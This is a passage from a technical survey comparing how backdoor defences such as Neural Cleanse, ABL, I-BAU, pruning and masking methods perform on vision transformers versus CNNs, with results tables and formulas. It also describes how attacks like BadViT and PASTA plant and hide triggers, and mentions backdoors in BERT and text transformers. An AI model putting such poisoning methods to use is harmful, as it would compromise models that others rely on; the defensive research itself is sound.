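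The 93-point difference under NAD is more than twice the 44-point difference between DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 under Trap and Replace. The cause could be the CNN, the settings of the defence or the strength of the overlay, but it is not the absence of convolutions. The D3 experiments used a mixing ratio of 0.2, which, according to the supplement, makes Blended harder to remove than the 0.1 that Zhu, Wei and colleagues used.

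Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor may depend on the learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes a schedule that first rises to a very high rate, 0.1, to remove the backdoor, and later peaks at only 0.001 to restore accuracy. Its tests used BackdoorBench's PreAct-ResNet18. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports a similar effect in a backdoored BERT, a transformer for text. The ASR fell sharply as the fine-tuning learning rate rose, though high rates could also hurt performance on clean text.

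People who fine-tune ViTs tend to choose low learning rates, because high ones can destroy what the model learned in pretraining. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) moved CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning defence for models that match images with text, from a ResNet-50 to ViT-B/32. It used learning rates of 0.000003 to 0.000005, chosen to preserve clean accuracy and not simply to get the lowest ASR. These rates are not directly comparable with 0.1 on a CNN, since the tasks and training methods differ. But a rate low enough to protect the pretrained weights may also protect the backdoor, and a benchmark would then record a failure on the ViT caused by the choice to protect accuracy.

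Defences that act during training also depend on how the training run proceeds. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained their CNNs for 200 passes over the data. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) fine-tuned a small ViT for ten passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.00002. ABL relies on how fast the error on each image falls, and the shorter run gives it far fewer passes in which to measure this. A pretrained ViT may also learn the clean images so quickly that the poisoned ones no longer stand out. The ViT study retuned ABL and I-BAU on three datasets, but it chose the settings using a white patch trigger, so they may not suit distributed triggers.

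### Attacks that never worked

Even a well-tuned defence gets a misleading score if the attack had already failed. LF, the low-frequency attack that stayed below 5% on BackdoorBench's ViTs, is an example. In the D3 experiments its ASR was 3.81% on ViT-B/16 with Tiny ImageNet. D3 lowered this to 0.21%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.72% to 57.03%, which gives a DER of

$$\frac{0.036-0.0269+1}{2}=0.505$$

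That is barely better than doing nothing. D3 has an average DER of 0.98 against the five attacks that worked on this ViT, all of which had undefended ASRs above 99%. Including LF lowers the average to 0.90, although the defence performed no worse. But including LF makes the defence look better on average final ASR, which falls from 1.27% to 1.10%, because an attack that never worked counts as one that the defence stopped.

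LF can also fail on CNNs. Its undefended ASR was 99.57% on PreAct-ResNet18 with GTSRB but 13.83% on VGG19-BN with CIFAR-10. Weak attacks distort a comparison between architectures only if they are more common with one architecture than with the other.

The size of a ViT can determine whether an attack works. Zhu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three ViTs on ImageNet-1K with the BadNets trigger. All three have 12 layers, but each token has 192 numbers in ViT-T, 384 in ViT-S and 768 in ViT-B. The table gives the ASR before and after their proposed defence.

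| Model | 1% poisoned: before | 1%: after | 10% poisoned: before | 10%: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 0.19% | 0.13% | 97.89% | 0.76% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.15% | 0.14% | 98.12% | 0.61% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.02% | 1.26% | 97.27% | 0.08% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the two smaller models learned no backdoor. The average DER over the three models, calculated from these rates and the clean accuracies, is 0.66 at 1% and 0.98 at 10%. The average is lower at 1% because the attack failed on two of the three models, but the averages alone might suggest that the defence struggles with low poisoning rates.

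This problem cannot explain every defence failure on ViTs. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Abad and colleagues, BadNets and Blended were about as strong on ViT-B/16 as on DenseNet-121, or stronger, yet many defences still did worst on the ViT. Filtering out failed attacks would give a more reliable estimate of the gap, but the gap might not disappear.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The defence in the table is based on the idea that pretraining changes how a network stores a backdoor. Zhu, Wang and colleagues add a small decoy branch beside the main network and train both on the poisoned data. A trigger is simple and looks similar in many images, so the branch learns it quickly. Extra loss terms push the branch and the main network towards different features and predictions, which keeps the main network from also learning the trigger. The defender deletes the branch after training. The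 branch has a few convolutional blocks for a CNN and six transformer blocks for a 12-layer ViT.

To show the effect of pretraining, Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets, one from ImageNet weights and one from random weights. They plotted the networks' features in two dimensions. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the pretrained network but mixed with the clean images in the other. They argue that when an attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained model, what the model learns about ordinary images and about the trigger is separate from the start, which makes defence easier.

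The two copies have the same architecture, so the difference in the plots comes from how training began. If poisoned images stand out more clearly in a pretrained network, defences that separate them from clean images should do better on a typical ViT than on a CNN trained from scratch. Pretraining could then be hiding part of a gap caused by architecture rather than creating the gap. However, the plots cover only one attack, and projecting features into two dimensions can exaggerate or conceal a separation.

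As further support, Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out that the size of the decoy hardly matters on ViT-B/16. The final ASR was 2.69% with one transformer block and below 0.1% with three, six or nine. On WRN-16-1 trained from scratch, size was critical for some attacks, such as WaNet, whose ASR was 1.33% with the standard two-block decoy but above 80% with one block or three. However, the ViT test used only BadNets, and on the CNN the ASR of BadNets was zero with every size of decoy. The easy trigger can therefore explain the ViT result even if pretraining played no part. Testing WaNet on the ViT would separate the two explanations.

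The decoy left an ASR of 0.08% on ViTs at a 10% poisoning rate, with clean accuracy of 81.79%, compared with 81.55% without a defence. Trap and Replace, which works on a similar principle, left an average ASR of 51% on ViT-B/16. The decoy's result shows that a branch designed for a ViT can trap a backdoor in one. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the design, because the two results come from different datasets and the 51% is an average over five attacks.

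### Comparisons that hold training constant

A CNN pretrained and fine-tuned like a ViT would be a better control than one trained from scratch. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested their decoy defence on one such network, a VGG-16 that they fine-tuned from ImageNet weights on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The defence cut the ASR from 100% to 0.01% for a white-square trigger and to 0.14% for a black-line trigger. Another defence, originally for language models, left ASRs of 8.81% and 10.81%. The decoy defence therefore worked on a pretrained CNN, on pretrained ViTs and on CNNs trained from scratch, so it shows no gap that pretraining or architecture would need to explain. They did not test this network with the defences that do show a gap, so the experiment does not help explain why those defences fail to transfer.

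ConvNeXt-tiny, the CNN with layer normalisation, would be another useful control, but Wu and colleagues report no defence results for it in their main text. Its training also may not have matched the ViT's. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.46%, much closer to that of PreAct-ResNet18 than to that of ViT-B/16. If a defence worked on this ConvNeXt and failed on the ViT, the cause could be attention, pretraining or model size, since ViT-B/16 has about three times as many weights.

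Testing defences on Swin would also help, because it is a transformer whose attention works within small windows, somewhat like convolutional filters. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Swin-S and DeiT-S models for five epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet to reach a high ASR, but ran no defences on them. It would be even better to test the defences that fail on BackdoorBench's ViT on Doan and colleagues' matched set of two ViTs and three CNNs, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If those defences also failed on BiT, one of the CNNs, pretraining would be a likely cause. If they worked on BiT and failed only on the ViTs, even after retuning, the third explanation would be much weaker.

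## Does rewriting a pruning defence for transformer parts restore it?

The first two explanations predict different results when a pruning defence is rewritten for a ViT. If the defence fails only because a ViT lacks the parts it relies on, the rewritten version should work. If a ViT spreads the trigger over many units that also do ordinary work, pruning could stop the backdoor only by also harming ordinary classification. Researchers have so far tried pruning the hidden units of the MLPs, the coordinates of the residual stream, and the inputs of the final classifier.

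### Pruning the hidden units of the MLPs

*PASTA* tests its attack, which uses a faint patch trigger, against Fine-Pruning and ANP, both of which it adapts to ViTs. For Fine-Pruning, the experimenters removed neurons from the MLPs at the end of the network, starting with those least active on clean images. In most cases, clean accuracy fell faster than the ASR. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ASR eventually reached zero, but the pruning also damaged clean accuracy. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy was close to zero by the end while the ASR was still high. Liu and colleagues had seen the opposite in their CNNs, where the ASR collapsed first.

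The experimenters tested ANP on ViT-Tiny using CIFAR-10. They learned masks for the MLP neurons and then removed neurons in steps of 5%. Removing 10% reduced clean accuracy to 27.6% but lowered the ASR by only 10.6%. Removing 20% reduced the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy was then 10%, no better than guessing, so the zero ASR is not evidence that ANP found the backdoor. The experimenters suspect that the neurons behind clean classification and those behind the backdoor are strongly correlated, as the second explanation predicts.

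However, the attacker in *PASTA* controls the whole training process and adjusts the trigger and the model together so that triggered images differ as little as possible from clean ones. *PASTA* does not test the adapted defences against an ordinary attack such as BadNets, so the failure could come from the attack rather than the ViT.

The early collapse in accuracy is also suspicious. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which ViTs still performed well after heavy pruning. ANP's objective includes a term meant to protect clean accuracy, yet its masks ruined the classifier after a 10% cut. Poor settings may be the cause, as the third explanation would suggest. Pruning a random 10% of the neurons would have shown whether ViT-Tiny is that fragile or whether ANP had selected neurons the classifier needed.

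Pruning MLPs may also miss the part of the model that the trigger affects most. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers around each MLP, so even deleting every hidden unit in the last layer's MLP would leave any trigger signal that had already reached the class token. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that matches images with text, and split its representation of an image into contributions from patches, attention heads and MLPs. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, especially in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs. If the same holds for ordinary classifiers, the patch trigger in the *PASTA* experiments worked mostly through the attention heads, while the pruning removed neurons in the MLPs.

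Pruning in every layer did not help against another attack. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) applied Fine-Pruning to MLP neurons in all 12 layers of a ViT and then fine-tuned it as usual. The ASR still averaged 92.51% with two of the attack's three triggers in the image, and was 100% with all three. Heavier pruning mainly lowered clean accuracy. This is another attack paper, though, and its attacker plants the backdoor without any data, so the result is weak evidence of how a ViT stores a trigger learned from poisoned images.

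Pruning a transformer does not always ruin it. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tested several pruning methods, including one that removes attention heads, on text transformers that classify the sentiment of sentences. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%, but 28% to 36% of the triggered sentences still changed label. With only two classes, ordinary errors would account for about 8%, so a good part of the backdoor remained.

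### Masking embedding dimensions

Dunnett and colleagues pruned a different part of the ViT and chose what to delete with a more elaborate method. Their defence, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns two pruned versions of the network together. One uses a mask that should delete the backdoor and keep clean classification, and the other uses the inverse mask, which should do the reverse. The two versions share most of their components, so neither is limited to half the network.

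For each component, the defender learns two numbers between 0 and 1, $a$ and $s$. The mask $a'$ and its inverse $\bar a'$ are

$$a'=\sigma(k[a-0.5])+s\,\sigma(k[0.5-a]),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma(k[0.5-a])+s\,\sigma(k[a-0.5])$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. If $s=1$, the two terms in each formula add up to 1, and both versions keep the component. If $s=0$ and $a=0.9$, the mask keeps the component and the inverse deletes it, provided $k$ is large. With $a=0.1$ it is the other way round.

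The defender uses clean images to adjust the masks until the masked network agrees with the original and the inversely masked network disagrees with it. The defender then computes a small change to each image that makes the original network misclassify it the same way the inversely masked network does. The inversely masked network has lost components that clean classification needs, so the change should work through the backdoor and can stand in for the unknown trigger. Finally, the defender adjusts the masks so that the masked network classifies the changed images correctly.

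IMS did well on CNNs. Across four CNNs, three datasets and eight attacks, when the defender had 100 clean images per class, it left a median ASR of 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for ANP and 12.4% for Fine-Pruning.

Dunnett and colleagues suppose that a ViT's backdoor may lie in particular embedding dimensions of each layer, which are coordinates among the 768 in a token's vector. They therefore masked embedding dimensions instead of channels. They also dropped a penalty meant to prevent excessive pruning, because ViTs tolerate heavy pruning. They tested IMS on ViT-B/16 models trained on GTSRB at a poisoning rate of 10%, using BadNets, BPP and the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives medians for 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class.

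| Attack | ASR: 2 | ASR: 10 | ASR: 100 | Accuracy loss: 2 | Accuracy loss: 10 | Accuracy loss: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.2% | 6.9% | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| BPP | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Input-aware | 67.4% | 73.4% | 67.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 1.9% |

The BadNets and BPP results are the best evidence that an adapted pruning defence can work on a ViT. Two images per class, or only 86 for GTSRB, were enough to remove most of the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. After pruning, the models also classified most triggered images correctly again, so the backdoor was separable from clean ability, at least in these models.

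With the input-aware attack, the backdoor survived and the classifier was barely damaged. In *PASTA*, by contrast, the backdoor's success and the classifier's performance fell together. Using fifty times as many clean images made no difference, so a shortage of data was probably not the problem.

Dunnett and colleagues name four attacks as difficult for both IMS and fine-tuning defences on CNNs: Blended, SSBA, the low-frequency attack LF and the label-preserving attack SIG. On the ViT, IMS failed against the input-aware attack, which is not one of these four, and they did not test it there against any of the four.

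The paper calls its ViT results preliminary. The test included no other defence, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning would have removed the same backdoors more easily. The paper also notes that embedding dimensions are only one possible pruning target and suggests the query, key and value matrices as another.

### Pruning the inputs of the classifier

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines pruning with a special kind of fine-tuning in a defence called LMR. LMR must first identify the target class, so the defender briefly trains the network to misclassify clean images and checks which class it then favours. This found the right class in every test, including those on a ViT.

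The first stage of the repair fine-tunes the network on clean images from the other classes. Besides the usual loss, it uses the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\neq c}z_j+m_1\big)$$

where $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $c$ is the suspected target class. The penalty is zero only if the target class scores at least $m_1$ below the best other class. Yang and colleagues normally set $m_1$ to 3. A further penalty keeps the correct class ahead of its nearest rival.

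In the second stage, the defender compares the weights for the target class before and after the first stage in the final layer, which turns features into class scores. The defender then deletes the inputs whose weights changed most and fine-tunes briefly to restore accuracy on that class. In a ViT, these inputs are the numbers in the class token after the last transformer layer. LMR therefore prunes nothing inside the transformer layers, although the fine-tuning changes their weights.

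The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports results for a ViT on 12 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues ran the competing defences only on CNNs, so the ViT results have no baselines, and the table shows the ViT alongside ResNet-34 instead. It gives the ASR after each defence. Without a defence, every ASR was above 98%. LIRA is an attack that learns a faint trigger.

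| Attack | Fine-Pruning, ResNet-34 | NAD, ResNet-34 | LMR, ResNet-34 | LMR, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.64% | 2.91% | 0.64% | 0.27% |
| Blended | 21.45% | 1.55% | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| WaNet | 9.36% | 15.91% | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| LIRA | 11.00% | 0.91% | 0.55% | 0.18% |

LMR worked about equally well on both networks. On the ViT, clean accuracy fell by three points under LIRA and by less than one point under the other attacks. Recovered accuracy was above 90% except for Blended, where it was 67.58%, so nearly a third of the overlaid images ended up in some other wrong class.

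Yang and colleagues state in the abstract on the conference website that most existing defences fail to generalise to transformers. They omit this claim from the published paper's abstract, and their experiments cannot support it because they include no ViT baselines.

The experiments also do not show that pruning is what makes LMR work on a ViT, because Yang and colleagues report no run without it. For one run, they plotted 2,000 triggered images. The network misclassified all of them before the repair, 420 late in the first stage and 387 after the second. Fine-tuning therefore produced nearly all of this improvement before any pruning took place. The main purpose of pruning is to stop the backdoor from returning when the defender fine-tunes the network again.

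The penalty on the target class clearly mattered on the ViT. With a deliberately low learning rate and very few clean images, ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 93.09%, while the full first-stage loss reduced it to 0.91%. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as badly on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 92.70%.

Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests why LMR can work without finding backdoor neurons. If $v$ is the shift that the trigger causes in the features reaching the final layer, the trigger raises the score of the target class $c$ relative to its strongest rival $b$ by roughly $(w_c-w_b)\cdot v$, where $w_c$ and $w_b$ are their weights. In the backdoored networks they plotted, $v$ pointed almost exactly along $w_c-w_b$. After the first stage, $v$ was shorter and less well aligned. Fine-tuning can weaken the trigger's effect like this whether $v$ is concentrated in ten coordinates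 or spread across all 768, so LMR's success on a ViT is compatible with both the first and the second explanation.

### Particular dimensions or a spread direction

Dunnett and colleagues suppose that a ViT's backdoor sits in particular embedding dimensions. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that features in the residual stream need not line up with those dimensions. They could both be right if the BadNets and BPP triggers line up with embedding dimensions and the input-aware trigger does not. The weight edit by Karayalçin and colleagues, which removes a direction instead of coordinates, did bring the ASR of the input-aware attack below 5% on CIFAR-100.

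But the edit had an advantage, because Karayalçin and colleagues computed the direction from the real trigger, while IMS had to approximate the trigger with altered images. On CNNs, IMS worked better when more of these images were classified as the target class, that is, when they were better substitutes for the trigger. If the substitutes for the input-aware trigger were poor, IMS would have failed even if the whole backdoor were in a single coordinate.

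The two successes are also less conclusive than they look, because a learned mask can cancel a trigger's effect without removing the trigger. Suppose the trigger changes four coordinates, which add 3, 2, −2 and −1 to the target class's score, for a total of 2. Deleting the second coordinate brings the total to zero, although the trigger still changes the other three. A mask trained to restore correct predictions could produce the same kind of cancellation when the trigger's changes are spread over hundreds of coordinates.

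To settle the matter, researchers would have to use the real trigger, so that a poor guess could not spoil the test. The quantity to measure is how much the trigger changes each unit's activation. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) argues that existing defences often misidentify backdoor neurons because they estimate this change inaccurately. With the trigger in hand, it can simply be measured. For the coordinates of the class token, Karayalçin and colleagues have in effect already done so, since the average changes are the entries of their trigger direction $r$. With $r$ scaled to length 1, its spread is

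$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i r_i^4}$$

which is 1 if a single coordinate carries the whole direction and 768 if all carry equal shares. For a direction drawn at random, it is about 257. A value near 10 would favour Dunnett and colleagues' hypothesis, and a value in the hundreds would count against it.

A small $N$ would not be enough, since clean classification might depend on the same few coordinates. Researchers who delete coordinates one by one, starting with the largest entries of $r$, would therefore need to track both clean accuracy and the ASR. They should repeat the test on MLP units and attention heads, and compare each with random deletions and with projecting out $r$. If the ASR fell sharply after a few deletions while clean accuracy held, pruning would be feasible in a ViT, and the adapted defences would have failed because they chose the wrong units. If both fell together under every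 kind of deletion, while projection removed only the backdoor, the second explanation would be right about pruning. Running the same test on a CNN with the same attack would show whether the difference is due to the architecture.

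## Do defences that need no convolutional parts also fail?

When a pruning defence rewritten for ViTs fails, the rewriting may be the cause. Some defences need no rewriting because they use only a network's inputs, outputs and gradients, which every classifier has. If these also fail on ViTs, missing convolutional parts cannot be the whole explanation. Trap and Replace is one such case. Researchers have also tested Neural Cleanse, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and I-BAU on ViTs in enough detail to show where each goes wrong.

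### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. It assumes that a small patch is enough to send any image to the target class of a backdoored network, while every other class needs a larger change. For each class $y$ in turn, the defender looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that solve

$$\min_{m,t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

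where $f$ is the network, $L$ is the classification loss and the $x_i$ are clean images. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class $y$. The second adds up the mask, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

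The defender now has one mask size $s_y$ per class and checks whether any of them is unusually small, using the anomaly index

$$A_y=\frac{|s_y-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 15, a class with a mask of 40 pixels has an index of 60/22.2, or 2.7. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. The defender can then paste the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the network until it ignores the trigger.

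In *We must protect the Transformers* (2023), Raj, Roy and colleagues ran this procedure on two CNNs, two pure self-attention models and two hybrids that combine convolution with attention. DeiT, one of the self-attention models, is a ViT designed to need less training data. The trigger worked on at least 96.5% of images in every network, so failed attacks don't distort the comparison. The table gives the anomaly index.

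| Network | Type | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer CNN | Convolution | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| ViT | Self-attention | wrong class | 1.71 |
| DeiT | Self-attention | wrong class | 1.31 |

Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in every network with some convolution. On CIFAR-10, a defender using it would have passed both self-attention models as clean. On GTSRB, the method narrowly picked the wrong class. The paper lists two mask sizes for each model, apparently for the chosen class and the true target, and in the ViT they were 0.81 and 0.819. Some of the successful detections were also narrow, with anomaly indexes of 2.17 and 2.18 on the CNNs.

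The reconstructed triggers were also less useful for repair. On GTSRB, accuracy after fine-tuning with the reconstructed trigger was 94.6% for ResNet-18 but 87.1% for the ViT. With the real trigger, the ViT reached 96%, so the reconstruction seems to be the weak step, not the unlearning. However, these figures cover only accuracy, not the ASR after repair. The Compact Transformer had the lowest accuracy, at 74%, even though Neural Cleanse had easily found its backdoor.

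### Why the reconstruction was poor

To find the cause, Raj and colleagues first counted the neurons whose activation rose when the trigger was present. They found no clear difference between architectures. The count is weak evidence about backdoors, though, because the original trigger activated slightly more neurons in clean models than in poisoned ones.

In a more informative test, they ranked neurons by the strength of their response to the real trigger and, separately, to the reconstructed one, then measured the overlap between the top of the two lists. Of the top 100 neurons, 59% matched in the 6-layer CNN and 45% in ResNet-18, but only 15% in the ViT and 24% in DeiT. The networks differ in size, which affects the number of chance matches, but these should be rare in all of them with only 100 neurons. In the self-attention models, Neural Cleanse had found a pattern that reached the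 target class largely through different neurons than the real trigger did.

That could mean that a ViT represents the trigger differently, as in the second explanation, or that the search had not finished. In the 6-layer CNN, the target class had a clearly smaller mask than the others after a third of the search. The search progressed more slowly on the ViT and DeiT, and at the end several classes still had very small masks. Raj and colleagues do not report whether a longer search or a different $\lambda$ would have helped.

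They suspect the cause is that a ViT reads an image in patches, while Neural Cleanse adjusts single pixels. As a preliminary check, they measured the distance between the real trigger and its reconstruction, which was 0.014 for a CNN and 0.023 for the ViT. The reconstruction was therefore worse for the ViT, but this doesn't show that patches were the cause. They propose searching over patches instead of single pixels.

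Pretraining is a less likely cause, because Neural Cleanse worked on ConViT, which the paper's GTSRB results list as fine-tuned, along with ViT and DeiT. The study is small and presented as work in progress, but it is one of the few to run the same defence on both kinds of network under the same attack. The result also fits the slight advantage that Abad and colleagues found for ResNet-18 when they used Neural Cleanse and two similar methods as detectors.

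### An attack built for ViTs

*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an attack paper, also tested Neural Cleanse. It first used an ordinary white square as the trigger on ImageNet and searched the first 40 classes. The anomaly index was 4.63 on ResNet-18 and 2.74 on DeiT-T, a small version of DeiT. As in the other study, the signal was weaker on the transformer, but this time Neural Cleanse identified the right target class on both models.

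They then tested their own attack, BadViT, whose trigger fills exactly one of the ViT's patches and is optimised to draw as much attention as possible in every layer. On DeiT-T, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.56, so the defender would still have suspected a backdoor, but it identified the wrong class as the target. The mask size for that class was only 11.12, compared with 331.95 for the real target.

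The trigger covers 16 × 16 = 256 pixels. The search ended with a larger mask than the attacker's, so it missed a better solution. Even a perfect search would have identified the wrong class, though, because 11 is far below 256.

Only the trigger differed between the two DeiT-T tests, so the wrong answer came from the attack rather than the architecture. BadViT cannot be used to compare a ViT with a CNN, because it builds its trigger from attention maps, which a ResNet does not have, so the white-square test is the fairer comparison.

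The other defence tests in the paper need the same care. Yuan and colleagues tried PatchDrop, a detector for ViTs by Doan and colleagues that repeatedly removes random patches and counts how often the prediction changes. At its best setting it flagged 99.6% of the triggered images, but they report that it flagged almost as many clean ones. (The paper labels this second figure the true negative rate, which would normally mean the opposite. The two rates stay close together at every setting, as they would for a detector that cannot tell the images apart.)

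They also conclude that Fine-Pruning, a CNN defence, does not work against BadViT when applied to the fully connected layers of DeiT-T, but it did defeat the attack once the pruned model was fine-tuned. Pruning alone failed, as removing 77% of the neurons in all 12 layers left an ASR of 19.47% and a clean accuracy of 16.78%. After 14 passes of fine-tuning, the ASR was 0.17% and clean accuracy was 68.67%, compared with 72.23% before the defence, giving a DER of 0.98. Without a run that used fine-tuning alone, it is unclear how much the pruning contributed.

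### ABL and I-BAU: two ways to unlearn

ABL works on the poisoned training set. In the early passes, the defender replaces each image's loss $\ell$ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed threshold. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above $\gamma$ and pushes it back up once it falls below. Clean images therefore hover around $\gamma$, but the network learns the trigger so easily that the loss on poisoned images drops further. The defender sets aside the images with the lowest loss, usually 1% of the training set, and later unlearns them by raising that loss.

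I-BAU needs a finished model and some clean images. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights. The inner problem looks for one small change $\delta$ that does the most harm when added to every image, as a trigger would. The outer problem adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Since the worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, I-BAU also takes into account how $\delta$ would shift when the weights change.

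In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, Zeyu Michael Li ran both on ViT-S against 11 attacks. Without a defence, the average ASR was above 96% on all three datasets. The table gives the ASR after each defence, in per cent. BATT transforms the whole image instead of adding a pattern, Smooth adds a low-frequency pattern, and $\ell_0$-inv and $\ell_2$-inv add optimised, inconspicuous ones.

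| Attack | CIFAR-10: I-BAU | CIFAR-10: ABL | GTSRB: I-BAU | GTSRB: ABL | Tiny ImageNet: I-BAU | Tiny ImageNet: ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, white square | 10.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BadNets, grid | 91.8 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 75.7 | 0.3 |
| TrojanNN, square | 68.3 | 99.6 | 5.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 99.7 |
| TrojanNN, watermark | 79.9 | 99.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 90.7 | 99.3 |
| Blended | 21.0 | 25.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
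| SSBA | 9.5 | 100.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 87.2 | 0.1 |
| BATT | 21.7 | 90.1 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| Smooth | 16.3 | 9.3 | 27.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_0$-inv | 10.3 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| $\ell_2$-inv | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 77.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 97.9 | 2.9 | 95.5 | 19.0 | 83.7 |
| Average | 31.6 | 58.2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 34.9 |

ABL and I-BAU both fail on ViTs some of the time, even though ViTs have every part these defences need. The failures follow no obvious pattern. After ABL, the BadNets grid still worked on every CIFAR-10 image but on almost none in Tiny ImageNet. I-BAU had the opposite result against SSBA, which it stopped on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet. The network is the same in every column, so a general property of ViTs cannot explain results that differ by nearly 100 points.

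I-BAU's results are probably better than they look. Its lowest ASRs cluster around 10% on CIFAR-10, 5.5% on GTSRB and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet, close to the share of test images that belong to the target class. The ASR probably counts those images as successful attacks, in which case even a perfectly repaired network would get about the same score. If so, I-BAU removed most of the backdoors on GTSRB. But it had an advantage there because it used 5,000 clean images from the test set. That may be why ten of the 11 repaired GTSRB models had a clean accuracy above 97%, higher than the undefended models.

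A few entries don't show whether the backdoor survived. For example, after I-BAU, the SSBA model on Tiny ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 0.66%, about the same as guessing among 200 classes. Its ASR of 87% is therefore not evidence that the trigger still worked.

### Why ABL failed on a ViT

ABL's failures in the table all happened during unlearning, not image selection, because Li gave it an unlearning set made up entirely of poisoned images. Li did this after checking that ABL's own selection was accurate for the white square on CIFAR-10.

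That step is extremely sensitive to its learning rate. On Tiny ImageNet, a rate of 0.0000001 left an ASR of 95.61%, while 0.0000002 cut the ASR to 0.25% and 0.000001 reduced clean accuracy to 3.06%. Li tuned the rate on each dataset with the white-square trigger, then used it against all 11 attacks on that dataset. As expected from this tuning, the white square was among the triggers that ABL removed on all three datasets.

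The size of the unlearning set probably matters too. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an unlearning set of 1% of the training images is only a tenth the size of the poisoned set. Li varied this share in a related defence on CIFAR-10. The ASR was still 100% for SSBA and 95.32% for Smooth when the ViT unlearned a tenth of the poisoned images, but both fell below 0.1% when it unlearned half.

These problems come from the settings, which favours the third explanation. Li ran neither ABL nor I-BAU on a CNN, so the table shows that both defences are unreliable on a ViT, but not whether they are less reliable there than on a ResNet.

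### Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning

Li's own defence, Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning (IEU), still uses unlearning but changes how the defender selects images. The defender first fine-tunes a ViT with a single transformer layer on the poisoned data. This small model learns the trigger quickly, and its predictions reach high confidence on poisoned images while their confidence on most clean images is still low.

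The defender then fine-tunes the main ViT, passing each image through the small model first. If the small model gives any class a probability above 0.95, the defender adds the image to a queue. Otherwise, the main ViT learns from it normally. Whenever the queue holds a full batch, the main ViT unlearns that batch. The unlearning rate is higher if the main ViT still classified the previous queued batch as the attacker wanted. With the white square on CIFAR-10, the small model flagged 95% of the poisoned images and 5.6% of the clean ones.

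The average ASR was 0.17% on CIFAR-10 and 1.02% on Tiny ImageNet, with clean accuracy within two points of the undefended models. The abstract gives the improvement as 33.83% on Tiny ImageNet and 31.46% on CIFAR-10. These are percentage-point differences between IEU and the better of two baselines on each dataset, which was ABL on Tiny ImageNet and I-BAU on CIFAR-10. If I-BAU's count does include images of the target class, its real ASR on CIFAR-10 was about 24%, and the improvement there is closer to 24 points than 31.

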